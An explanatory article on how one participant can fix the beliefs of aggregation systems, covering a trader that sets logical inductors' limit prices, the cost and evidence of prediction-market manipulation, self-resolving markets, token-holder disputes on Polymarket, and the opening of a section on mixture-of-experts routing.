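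Under the Occam bounds, the limit price of an undecidable sentence φ is at least C·2^(−κ) and at most 1 − C·2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ and C is a positive constant. Complicated sentences can therefore have limit prices closer to 0 or 1 than simple ones can. C must vary from one logical inductor to another, because Eisenstat's construction lets a designer set the limit price of any one undecidable sentence as close to 0 as desired.

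Limit prices must also be consistent with one another. For example, if φ implies ψ, ψ's limit can't be lower than φ's. These conditions leave a wide range of possible limits, and proofs alone don't determine which one the price of φ approaches.

### Budgets and the market maker

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from a numbered list of all efficient traders. Each trader appears in many versions, one for every whole-dollar budget b. The version with budget b trades normally unless its orders could leave it more than b dollars down in some plausible world, in which case the algorithm shrinks them. The algorithm then multiplies the orders of trader k's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. In any plausible world, all these versions together can lose at most

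the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b = 2 dollars.

The market maker works out how the combined order depends on the day's prices and looks for prices at which the order can gain almost nothing. With only one sentence, if the traders want to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, their orders cancel at some price in between. If they want to buy at every price, the market maker charges a full dollar, and nobody can profit from buying at that price. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm finds them approximately, by brute-force search, so that the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

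So no efficient trader exploits the market. If one did, one of its budgeted versions would too. The other versions can lose at most $2 in total, so the combined order would gain without limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### A trader called Vice

Eisenstat adds one more trader, Vice, to the combined order. Vice has a target price a for the sentence φ, and each day it orders a − p shares, where p is that day's price. With a target of 0.9, it buys 0.2 shares when the price is 0.7 and sells 0.05 shares when the price is 0.95. The algorithm doesn't limit Vice's budget or scale down its orders. This exemption is Vice's only privilege, because its strategy is simple enough that ordinary traders on the list also follow it.

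Suppose φ is undecidable and its price settled at 0.7. Vice would buy 0.2 shares a day, and in the worlds where φ is true it would gain 0.2 × $0.30 = $0.06 a day. Those worlds remain plausible forever, so Vice's gain there would grow without limit. But the market maker keeps the combined gain of all traders below $1, and the ordinary traders can't lose more than $2, so Vice can never gain more than $3. The price therefore can't settle at 0.7. If it settled above 0.9, Vice would sell every day and gain without limit in the worlds where φ is false, which the market maker also rules out.

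The ordinary traders could keep the price at 0.7 for a while by selling Vice its 0.2 shares a day. In the worlds where φ is true, this would cost them 6 cents a day, so their $2 would run out after 33 days. An ordinary trader with Vice's strategy couldn't outlast them, because at a price of 0.7 it would lose 14 cents a day, before scaling, in the worlds where φ is false, and would soon reach its budget.

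### How much Vice can lose

If Vice's losses had no limit, another trader might be able to win unlimited sums from it, and the market would no longer be a logical inductor. On a day with price p, Vice gains (a − p)(1 − p) if φ is true and −(a − p)p if φ is false. Weighting these two results by a and 1 − a gives

a(a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a)(a − p)p = (a − p)²,

which is never negative. By the standard of someone who gives φ probability a, Vice never makes a bad trade.

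Let T be Vice's total gain so far in the worlds where φ is true, and F its total gain where φ is false. Adding up the days gives

aT + (1 − a)F = the sum of (a − p)² over all days so far.

The market maker keeps Vice's gain to at most some limit L in every plausible world, so T and F are both at most L. Since the left side can't be negative, F must then be at least −L·a/(1 − a), and T at least −L·(1 − a)/a.

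Eisenstat's proof doesn't give L a value. The constants in *Logical Induction* give L = 3, which is the $1 the combined order can gain plus the $2 the ordinary traders can lose. The figures below come from these formulas with L = 3.

| Target a | Most Vice can lose if φ is true | Most Vice can lose if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 | $3 |
| 0.9 | $0.33 | $27 |
| 0.99 | $0.03 | $297 |
| 0.999 | $0.003 | $2,997 |

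With a target of 0.9, then, Vice can lose at most $27 to the other traders. The combined gain is below $1, so if we single out one budgeted version of an ordinary trader, and the remaining versions lose at most $2, its scaled-down gain can't exceed $30. Without Vice, the limit would be $3. Undoing the scaling may turn $30 into an enormous sum for a trader far down the list, but that sum is still finite. No efficient trader exploits the market, so it is a logical inductor.

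The left side of the same equation stays below 3, so the squared distances between the price and Vice's target add up to less than 3 over all days. This means the price is 0.1 or more away from the target on fewer than 300 days. If Vice placed orders 300 times as large, the price would stay within 0.1 of the target from the first day, and the ceiling on Vice's losses would be the same.

Vice needs only a large budget, not an exemption from budgets. With a target of 0.9, it can't lose more than $27, so a $28 limit would never constrain it. The ordinary traders' combined budget is $2, so Vice would have about 93% of the money. In a linear pool, if a component with 93% of the weight answers without seeing the others, they can still move the result within an interval 0.07 wide. Vice can bring the price to exactly 0.9 in the limit because its orders respond to the price, which gives it the same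 advantage as a component that answers last.

### What happens when a proof arrives

The loss bound depends on both kinds of world remaining plausible. Once the deductive process publishes φ, φ is true in every plausible world, so the market maker's guarantee no longer limits F, which could then grow while T fell without limit. At a price of 0.95, for example, Vice would keep selling 0.05 shares a day and lose a quarter of a cent each day to the buyers.

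No other design could hold the price of a provable sentence at 0.9 and keep the market a logical inductor, because a trader could buy one share a day and make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents on each. The same argument applies to refutable sentences, with selling in place of buying.

However, Vice has the same control over a decidable sentence as over an undecidable one until a proof or refutation appears. The bounds hold on every day that φ is still true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The designer therefore doesn't have to know which sentences are undecidable, which no algorithm can determine in general. A Vice that stopped trading once the deductive process settled φ would have lost a limited amount by then, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Such a Vice could have held the price of the Riemann hypothesis near 0.1 until its proof appeared in November 2026, losing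 no more than $27.

The designer can set prices for a limited period without Vice. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. Their example is a market that sets every price to zero on day 23. The criterion concerns only the long run, so a designer could write in all the prices by hand for a million days. Vice adds permanent control over the sentences that stay undecided.

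### Several sentences at once

Eisenstat states his theorem for universal inductors, Garrabrant's variant of logical inductors. Each day, a universal inductor's prices form a proper probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, in which each bit stands for the answer to one yes-or-no question. The inductor starts without any theorems, and conditioning it on the theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC turns it into a logical inductor for that theory.

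Vice can control any finite number of sentences. The designer lists every combination of answers and gives each a positive fraction, with the fractions adding up to 1. Vice then trades every combination towards its fraction. Two unrelated undecidable sentences have four combinations, which might get 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The ceiling on Vice's losses depends on the smallest fraction, and here it is 3 × 0.99/0.01 = $297. The ceiling rises quickly as sentences are added. Ten such sentences have 1,024 combinations, at least one of which must get 1/1,024 or less, so the ceiling is at least 3 × 1,023 = $3,069.

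A trader that controls the price of one sentence also limits the prices of logically related sentences. If Vice brings the continuum hypothesis to 0.9 in a logical inductor for ZFC, every sentence that follows from the hypothesis must end up at 0.9 or above. Every sentence that contradicts it must end up at 0.1 or below, including the claim that exactly one size of infinity lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Vice doesn't have to trade in these sentences, because other traders profit from any inconsistency until it disappears.

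To Eisenstat's knowledge, this was the first construction of a logical inductor with a known limit price for an undecidable sentence. For the original algorithm, the limit may depend on details such as the order in which the designer lists the traders, and nobody has a practical way to calculate it. An ordinary logical inductor's belief about the continuum hypothesis may therefore be as arbitrary as one Vice has fixed, even though nobody chose it.

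### What no trader can fix

The chosen values must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor can't become certain of an undecidable sentence. There must also be only finitely many of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the sentences and they are consistent with the axioms, a logical inductor must give a positive probability to all of them being true together. If a market treated an infinite list of unrelated undecidable sentences as fair coin tosses, that probability would be zero. Vice could therefore make the first thousand sentences behave like coin tosses, but not the whole list.

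Eisenstat's second theorem gives a more general limitation. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let W be an infinite string of answers that no program can find, even one that may revise its guess about each answer any finite number of times. Let the target distribution give W probability 1. Every universal inductor's limiting distribution gives W probability zero, so its distance from the target is 1, the greatest possible.

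To see why, suppose the limit gave W some positive probability. Among the strings that share a long enough beginning with W, W would have more than half of the probability. Given that beginning, a program could find each later bit by following the inductor's prices and choosing the more probable value. Each choice might change as the prices moved, but it would eventually settle on the right value. This contradicts the assumption that no such program exists.

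This theorem concerns distributions over infinitely many answers, so it doesn't weaken Vice's control over any finite list of answers. Eisenstat's first theorem guarantees that, for any distribution and any finite list of events that each depend on finitely many bits, some universal inductor gives those events limiting probabilities arbitrarily close to the distribution's.

A commenter on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* mentions another restriction. Every logical inductor is a computer program, so they can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, unlike the real numbers between 0 and 1. Most of those real numbers are therefore not the limit price of φ in any logical inductor. This hardly matters to a designer, since fractions come as close as necessary to any real number.

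### Averages and fixed prices

Vice might seem unnecessarily elaborate, because the designer could instead publish the average of two logical inductors' prices for φ every day. Neither price can converge to exactly 1 if φ is undecidable, but one could converge to 0.82 and the other to 0.98. The average would then converge to 0.9, just as in a linear pool.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that such an average need not be a logical inductor. The counterexample gives equal weight to an ordinary inductor and one whose traders have much more computing time. On a certain list of sentences, the ordinary inductor's prices are near 0.5, while the stronger one's are already near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. The average is then near 0.75 for true sentences and near 0.25 for false ones. An efficient trader can tell from the price which sentences are true, buy those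 at 0.75, sell the others at 0.25, and earn about 25 cents each time the deductive process settles one. The average is therefore exploitable, even though neither inductor is exploitable on its own.

Publishing a fixed list of prices doesn't work either, even if the list is the limit of a logical inductor. The axioms leave some infinite lists of yes-or-no questions completely open. The first m questions in such a list have 2^m possible combinations of answers, whose prices add up to $1, so at least one combination costs 2^(−m) dollars or less. A trader can go through all the combinations for every m, buying a dollar's worth of one each day and selling it the next day at the same price. It never risks more than a dollar. But when it holds a combination that costs a tenth of a cent, its shares would be worth $1,000 in some plausible world, and it will later buy even cheaper combinations. Its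 net worth has no upper limit, so by the definition it exploits the market.

Some researchers think this suggests the criterion is too strict, because the trader always sells before its lucky combination could pay off. But under the current criterion, a designer can't just write down a table of final beliefs. With Vice, the other prices can keep adjusting to one another while the chosen price approaches its target.

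### Two Vices, and unlimited money

Suppose two designers each add a Vice for the same undecidable sentence, one with a target of 0.9 and the other with a target of 0.2. Their orders add up to

(0.9 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 2(0.55 − p),

which is the order of a single Vice with a target of 0.55 that trades twice as much. The price therefore converges to 0.55, and the market is still a logical inductor. If the Vice with the higher target places orders three times as large, the limit is (3 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725. In general, the limit is a linear pool of the targets, with the size of each Vice's orders as its weight.

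Two opposing Vices have very different costs from a single Vice. With orders of equal size and a price of 0.55, the Vice with target 0.9 buys 0.35 shares a day from the other. It loses about 19 cents a day in the worlds where φ is false, and its opponent loses about 16 cents a day where φ is true. The market as a whole is safe because one Vice's loss is the other's gain, but the losses never end, so each Vice needs unlimited funds. If one had only a fixed budget, it would eventually have to stop and leave the price to its opponent.

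Even an unlimited Vice places an order of limited size each day. Participants in an online discussion of logical induction considered a more extreme case, in which a few traders have infinite money to back certain axioms and the market has no theorem prover. One participant pointed out that the existing algorithm would fail, because the fixed-point argument that finds the prices doesn't allow infinite orders, but guessed that a family of traders with ever larger funds might replace the prover. If the traders' axioms contradicted one another, either no price would balance the orders or every price would. Nobody in the discussion proved that such a market would work. If it did, its infinitely rich traders would resemble the prover, since they would in effect declare which sentences are true.

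### Every logical inductor as a market with a balancing trader

Vice shows that adding a trader can change a logical inductor's limits. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a kind of converse, that any logical inductor's prices could have come from a market containing all efficient traders and one additional trader.

The proof begins with the prices and a single efficient trader. The additional trader, M, takes the opposite side of every order this trader places at those prices, so total orders are zero and the market clears. M's losses equal the efficient trader's gains, which have an upper limit because that trader doesn't exploit the prices. M can therefore afford these trades with any budget above that limit. The argument extends to all efficient traders at once, as long as their combined budget is finite. According to Wentworth, the only choices in constructing a logical inductor's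 prices are therefore the traders' budgets and M.

A commenter objected that this isn't the kind of market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe. In their algorithm, no trader takes the other side of the combined order. The market maker finds prices at which that order can't gain much. The commenter accepted that one could add a trader on the other side, and that neither side could then gain or lose without limit. The theorem therefore still holds, but M may exist only in the description, not in the algorithm that produced the prices.

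If M took the opposite side of every order at every possible price, every price would clear the market, so M would not select the actual ones. To do that, M would also need something like Vice's order, which would push each price towards a value M's designer had already put into it. Such a trader can reproduce any logical inductor, but only because it was given those values. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every logical inductor contains a dominant trader whose removal would change its beliefs.

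### How far apart two inductors can be

In 2016 Garrabrant asked, and left open, whether the limits of any two universal inductors must dominate each other. One distribution dominates another if, for some fixed ε > 0, it gives every finite string of answers at least ε times the probability the other gives it.

Vice leaves this question open. Suppose two inductors differ only in Vice's target for φ, which is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Their probabilities for φ differ by a factor of nine, which an ε of 1/9 allows. A counterexample would need a sequence of ever longer strings on which the ratio between the two inductors' probabilities is unbounded.

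If the answer is yes, the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions would hold in both directions. If new axioms then settled one undecidable sentence after another, the two inductors would come to agree about the sentences still to be settled, almost regardless of what the answers were. Vice's influence would last only as long as the axioms stayed the same. If the answer is no, two inductors that both meet the criterion might keep disagreeing however many answers they learned.

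## Prediction markets, where money moves prices and somebody declares the outcome

The traders in a logical inductor are programs with imaginary budgets. In a real prediction market, people or software stake money on shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price of a share is the market's probability for the event. A rich trader can try to push the price to a chosen value by buying or selling shares. Whoever declares the outcome can also control the price without owning any shares, because traders get paid for forecasting the declaration.

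### How money becomes weight

In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what fraction of their money bettors should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability p, and a "yes" share, which pays $1 if the event happens, is priced at P. If p is above P, she should spend a fraction (p − P)/(1 − P) of her money on "yes" shares. If p is below P, she should spend (P − p)/P of it on "no" shares, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. She should stake nothing if p equals P, and all her money if she is certain of the outcome.

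Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if all traders follow the Kelly rule and ignore their own effect on the price, buying and selling balance when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. The market is therefore a linear pool of those beliefs.

Suppose the weather service's five forecasters trade with each other. The senior forecaster has $800 and each of her four colleagues has $50. The price of rain is then 0.77, the same as in the linear pool. She spends 57% of her money, $452, on 587 "yes" shares, and her colleagues together spend $135 on 587 "no" shares. When the airport stays dry, she loses her stake and has $348 left, so her share of the money falls from 80% to 35%, the same weight Bayes' rule gave her after the dry day.

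In general, a payout multiplies each trader's money by the probability the trader gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures therefore holds here, with a trader's initial share of the money as the prior weight. The market can improve even if the traders learn nothing. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs, and the price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money kept moving to the traders whose beliefs were nearest to that frequency.

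A market on the ancient afternoon would also start at 0.77, but it would never pay out. If the organisers eventually cancelled it and refunded the stakes, the senior forecaster would still have 80% of the money. Kelly's rule even recommends the same stakes when a refund is very likely, because a refund leaves traders with the same amount of money whatever they staked. (This ignores what the money could have earned elsewhere.)

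Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of the amount Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader's weight equals her money times that fraction. If the senior forecaster stakes her full recommended amount and her four colleagues each stake a fifth of theirs, her weight rises to 95% and the price to 0.87. When nobody has evidence, the traders who realise it will probably bet least, leaving the most confident traders to set the price.

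### Whether markets select good forecasters

Economists have long argued that traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to better-informed ones and so stop influencing prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this is true. In their 1992 model, everyone saves the same share of their wealth, and the traders who survive are those whose investments are closest to Kelly's rule applied to the true probabilities. A trader with correct beliefs who stakes too much or too little can lose out to someone with worse beliefs whose stakes are closer to that rule.

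Their 2006 paper lets traders choose how much to save. If people can trade claims on every possible event and total resources are bounded, then attitudes to risk no longer determine who survives. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth. But patience can compensate for error. Suppose one trader thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, which adds an average of 0.020 to her logarithmic loss per toss. She values consumption after the next toss at 99% of consumption now, while a rival with perfectly accurate beliefs values it at 95%. Her greater patience gives her an advantage of 0.041 per toss, which more than offsets her error, so she eventually owns almost everything. If people can't trade claims on some events, traders with accurate beliefs may also end up with almost none of the wealth.

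Accuracy in these models means giving high probabilities to events that happen and pay out, so selection, like Bayes' rule, doesn't depend on what traders believe about the ancient afternoon. Selection can even concentrate influence over unsettled questions, because a trader who gets rich by forecasting the weather can spend the money in any market.

### What it costs to move a price

Kelly bettors in the model ignore their effect on the price, but a trader who wants to dictate a belief cares about little else. How much this costs depends on the market's trading rules. A common choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. An automated market maker is always willing to trade, and it raises the price of "yes" shares as people buy them. If it has sold Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, the price of "yes" is

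e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where b is a number that the organiser chooses. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price. Buying "yes" shares until the price rises from p0 to p1 costs

b·ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)).

The buyer can lose at most what she paid, since the shares are worthless if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, her profit is b·ln(p1/p0). With b = 100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 220 shares, which cost $161. The buyer either loses the $161 or gains $59.

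The rule rewards honesty, because a trader who cares only about the payout from her current trade expects to earn the most by moving the price to her own belief. Someone who believes 0.5 but pushes the price to 0.9 expects to lose $51, and a rival who also believes 0.5 can expect to gain the same $51 by pushing it back.

| Price after a push from 0.5 (b = 100) | Cost of the push | Expected loss for someone who believes 0.5 | Rival's cost of pushing the price back to 0.5 |
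|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $51 | $9 | $34 |
| 0.9 | $161 | $51 | $59 |
| 0.99 | $391 | $161 | $68 |
| 0.999 | $621 | $276 | $69 |

Pushing a price to an extreme therefore costs much more than reversing the move. In a logarithmic pool, a component can claim a probability of 0.999999999 without paying anything. In this market, moving the price from 0.5 to that level would cost about $2,000, and a rival could reverse it for less than $70.

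### Why rivals may leave a wrong price alone

Suppose a manipulator wants to keep the price at 0.9 in a market that will settle next week, while everyone else thinks the probability is 0.5. Each time a rival pushes the price back, the manipulator must spend another $161 to restore it. After ten rounds she has spent $1,610, all of which she loses if the event doesn't happen. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate, because the chance to profit by trading against her gives other people a reason to become informed.

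This argument depends on whether and when the market pays out. At a price of 0.9, a "no" share costs 10 cents, and a rival who puts the probability at 0.5 expects it to pay 50 cents on average if the market settles. If she loses her stake when the market never settles, buying even one share is worthwhile only if the chance of settlement is above 20%. If settlement is certain but distant, she has to compare the share with what the money could earn elsewhere. At 5% interest a year, 10 cents grows to 50 cents in 33 years, so she should not buy if the payout is further away than that.

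Smaller errors are even less attractive to correct. At a price of 0.55, a "no" share costs 45 cents, so the rival needs either a better than 90% chance of settlement or a certain payout within about two years.

If the organisers refund all stakes when a question proves unanswerable, the rival neither gains nor loses money by correcting the price, and the manipulator's trades also cost nothing. The price then stays at the level set by the last person who cared enough to trade.

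Under the logarithmic rule, a rival who sells her shares back before settlement gets exactly what she paid for them unless other traders have moved the price. On a question that will never settle, her profit therefore depends entirely on what other traders do. Logical inductors avoid this problem by valuing traders' holdings in every world that remains plausible, but a cash market has no equivalent.

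### Attempts to move prices

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in which some traders had an incentive to distort the price. The other traders offset this bias by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market remained as accurate as before. But laboratory markets differ from real ones, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Laboratory traders are typically students with simple information about abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn, and most studies can run only a handful of markets.

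Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried to manipulate two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election by making 15 bets. The bets moved prices, but other traders soon brought them back close to their earlier levels. Rhode and Strumpf also studied attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to make their chances look better. It is hard to judge whether those attempts worked, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without them.

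Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this difficulty by randomising. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market they made a single bet that raised the price by five percentage points, made one that lowered it by five, or did nothing. They excluded markets where the bet would have cost more than $2.

The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at about 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half the effect of a bet costing at most $2 lasted two months. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points at an average cost of about $16. The gap seemed to shrink faster there, but it was still visible after six days.

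In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets, although this difference was only weakly significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

The experimenters' explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. A trader with no outside estimate sees a higher price and concludes that the event is more likely than she thought. In their simulations, a five-point push to the price faded by about 40% when traders ignored this evidence and didn't fade at all when they adopted the price as their belief. Pushes also lasted longer when traders initially disagreed more. Under this model, manipulation would be easier on an unsettled question, where traders disagree and may have no outside estimate to consult. Rasooly and Rozzi note that very long-running markets may be relatively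 easy to manipulate, but they excluded markets due to settle after 2025 because other platforms have few like them.

A much larger example comes from Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain. One trader, using at least four accounts, bet heavily on Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Fortune (2024) put the profit at about $40 million from two markets, the larger of which had grown to $3.6 billion. These figures don't show how far the bets moved the price, or whether the trader wanted to influence it. But the trader can now bet the winnings on questions that the election result has no bearing on.

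Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested language models as traders. Three models traded in each of 1,772 markets under the logarithmic rule with b = 100. Each model had £1,000, enough to push the price from 0.5 to 0.99998 on its own. The models received different pieces of private evidence, which together determined the answer.

The median final price implied a probability of almost 1 for the correct answer in the two easier types of market, 0.73 in a harder type, and 0.5 in the hardest. The hardest type involved three yes-or-no facts, all of them "yes". Each trader saw two of the facts, and "yes" shares paid only if exactly two of the three were "yes". A trader who sees two "yes" facts can't tell whether the third is also "yes", so the first trader should set the price at 0.5 and the second should leave it there. The third trader can work out the answer from what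 the others did, but only by reasoning about what they know about one another, and most teams failed.

Galanis also varied the starting price between 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as a form of manipulation. This made no detectable difference on average, but it did matter in the hardest type of market. There, among the markets with the largest errors, those that started closer to the truth ended further from it.

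In April 2026, Galanis tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then frontier models. Results improved in the three easier types. In the hardest type, these models mostly replaced confident wrong answers with prices near 0.5. A missing payout can't explain their failures, since every market paid according to the correct answer. However, no trader in the experiment was trying to bring about a particular price.

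None of these studies used questions that could never settle. The laboratory, language-model and election markets all resolved. Of the 817 Manifold markets, 46 had resolved after 60 days, and the rest were due to resolve by the end of 2025. The gap was still 5.9 points in the 771 open markets, which is probably the closest available evidence on how prices behave without a payout. But traders in those markets still expected a payout, so a question that everybody knows will never settle may be easier to manipulate.

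### Paying traders according to a last reporter's belief

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays out even if nobody ever learns the answer. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give their own probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last person's report takes the place of the outcome.

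If the price was q0 before a trader changed it to q, and the last reporter says r, the trader receives

r·ln(q/q0) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q0)).

Suppose the price was 0.5 and the last reporter says 0.7. A trader who reported 0.7 receives 0.082, one who reported 0.8 receives 0.054, and one who left the price at 0.5 receives nothing. A trader who can't influence the last reporter therefore does best by reporting what she expects the last reporter to say.

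If everyone is honest and reasons from the same prior, this is also what she believes herself. The last reporter will then know everything she has revealed, plus whatever later traders contribute, so she can't expect that person to end up with a higher probability than hers. If she did, she would have a reason to raise her own probability now.

However, a trader may be able to mislead the last reporter. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the price is 0.5 and a trader's evidence could lead her to believe either 0.49 or 0.99. She believes 0.49, and the next person, who is the last to report, has almost no evidence. If she reports 0.49, she receives almost nothing. If she claims 0.99, the last reporter believes her and also reports about 0.99, and she receives about 0.64.

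To prevent this, the market pays by the formula only those traders who have at least k others after them, and it pays the last k a flat fee. If each later trader brings independent evidence, the effect of a lie shrinks at least geometrically as k grows. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium for large enough k, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

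The proof assumes that:

- traders are rational and don't mind risk, and all of them know this about one another;
- they share the same prior;
- different pieces of evidence lead a trader to different beliefs;
- the traders' pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the true answer is given;
- each trader's evidence carries at least some minimum amount of information, and no single piece is decisive.

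These assumptions may be roughly right for the questions Srinivasan and colleagues have in mind, such as the effect of a policy or whether a social media post is misinformation. People have evidence about these even if nobody can check the answer. But no trader has any evidence about the ancient afternoon, which violates the last assumption. The assumption of a shared prior is a more general problem. If traders have the same evidence and still disagree, they must have started from different priors or reasoned differently, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

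Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either. If everyone expects the last reporter to say 0.9 whatever happens, everyone does best by saying 0.9, and a trader who moves the price from 0.9 to 0.5 loses 0.37. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible than honesty because only the first person to move the price earns anything. But a trader who could convince the others that the market would close at 0.9 would cause it to close there, and would earn 0.37 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9. In another equilibrium, everyone swaps "yes" and "no".

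The last reporter has even more control. She receives the same fee whatever she says, so she can set the final belief, and therefore everyone's payouts, at no cost. The random closing time makes it hard to know who will be last, but someone with enough accounts to make 80% of the reports would be last about 80% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging the last several people's reports to make payouts less erratic, which would also reduce the last reporter's control. They also mention having trusted people report last, in which case those people would in effect declare the outcome.

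*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more critical of ordinary prediction markets that settle on their own final price, describing them as bubbles with no fundamental value. It mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But this is no evidence that such markets work, because the traders had expected the replications to determine their payouts.

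### When token holders declare the outcome

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to declare outcomes. As *Whether Is Not When* (2026) explains, each market has a written rule that decides its outcome. Someone proposes a result, anyone can dispute it during a set period, and holders of UMA's digital token vote on disputed results. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. A vote takes two to four days, and voters who choose the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

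In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. The market settled as "yes", and many users suspected a large token holder had manipulated the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* states that one such holder cast enough votes to sway the result. Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon but let the result stand and refused refunds.

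People could check whether Ukraine had agreed to the deal, so a false declaration can override the evidence even on a question with a checkable answer. It also changes who has influence later. At a price of 0.09, a Kelly bettor who gave "yes" a probability of 0.05 would have lost 44% of her money, while one who gave it 0.5 would have multiplied his by more than five. The traders who were right about Ukraine would then have less weight in every later market, and those who were wrong about Ukraine, or who correctly predicted the voters' decision, would have more.

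According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. The 13 largest controlled more than 65%, which was enough to pass a decision. The top five could also have blocked any decision, because the remaining 54.4% of votes was not enough to pass one.

UMA is designed to make buying a supermajority of tokens cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. This protects less against people who already own the tokens, or whose gains from a false result come from elsewhere. *SoK* also points out that voters have an incentive to side with the expected majority even when they think it is wrong. This incentive works well when the truth is obvious, because everyone expects the others to vote for it. But if voters expect a large holder to support a false answer, they may follow, so that holder's influence can extend well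 beyond their own votes.

Some disputes are about what the question means. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and token holders had to decide whether this was enough. Nine of them controlled half the voting power. A claim of permanent peace can be falsified but not verified. At least once a dispute begins, traders in such a market are forecasting how the token holders will interpret "permanent".

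In other cases the facts don't fit the available options. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) recounts that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz chess title, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome to be "true". In a more recent dispute, reported in Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), two traders sued Polymarket after a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin settled as "no". They argue that the settlement was wrong because Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing.

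*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes that language models interpret the rules and settle cases too complicated for simple automation, while people still decide the truly ambiguous ones. A model in this role could control prices without money or tokens. If it consistently misread a certain kind of rule and nobody challenged it, traders would learn to forecast the misreading.

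## Mixture-of-experts networks and what a dominant expert controls

Bayesian mixtures and prediction markets change their components' weights when outcomes arrive, whereas a mixture-of-experts network computes new weights for its experts at every token (a word or part of a word). Many large language models use this design because it lets them have many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than they use on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token. Its 6,144 experts are parts of a single network, so it is less clear than in a market what it would mean for one of them to dictate a belief.

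### How a layer combines its experts

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. In an ordinary model, a single block then processes the vector. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a gate. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard procedure:

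1. The gate multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives every expert a score.
2. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing.
3. The gate turns the k scores into weights that sum to one, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. It then adds this sum to the token's vector.

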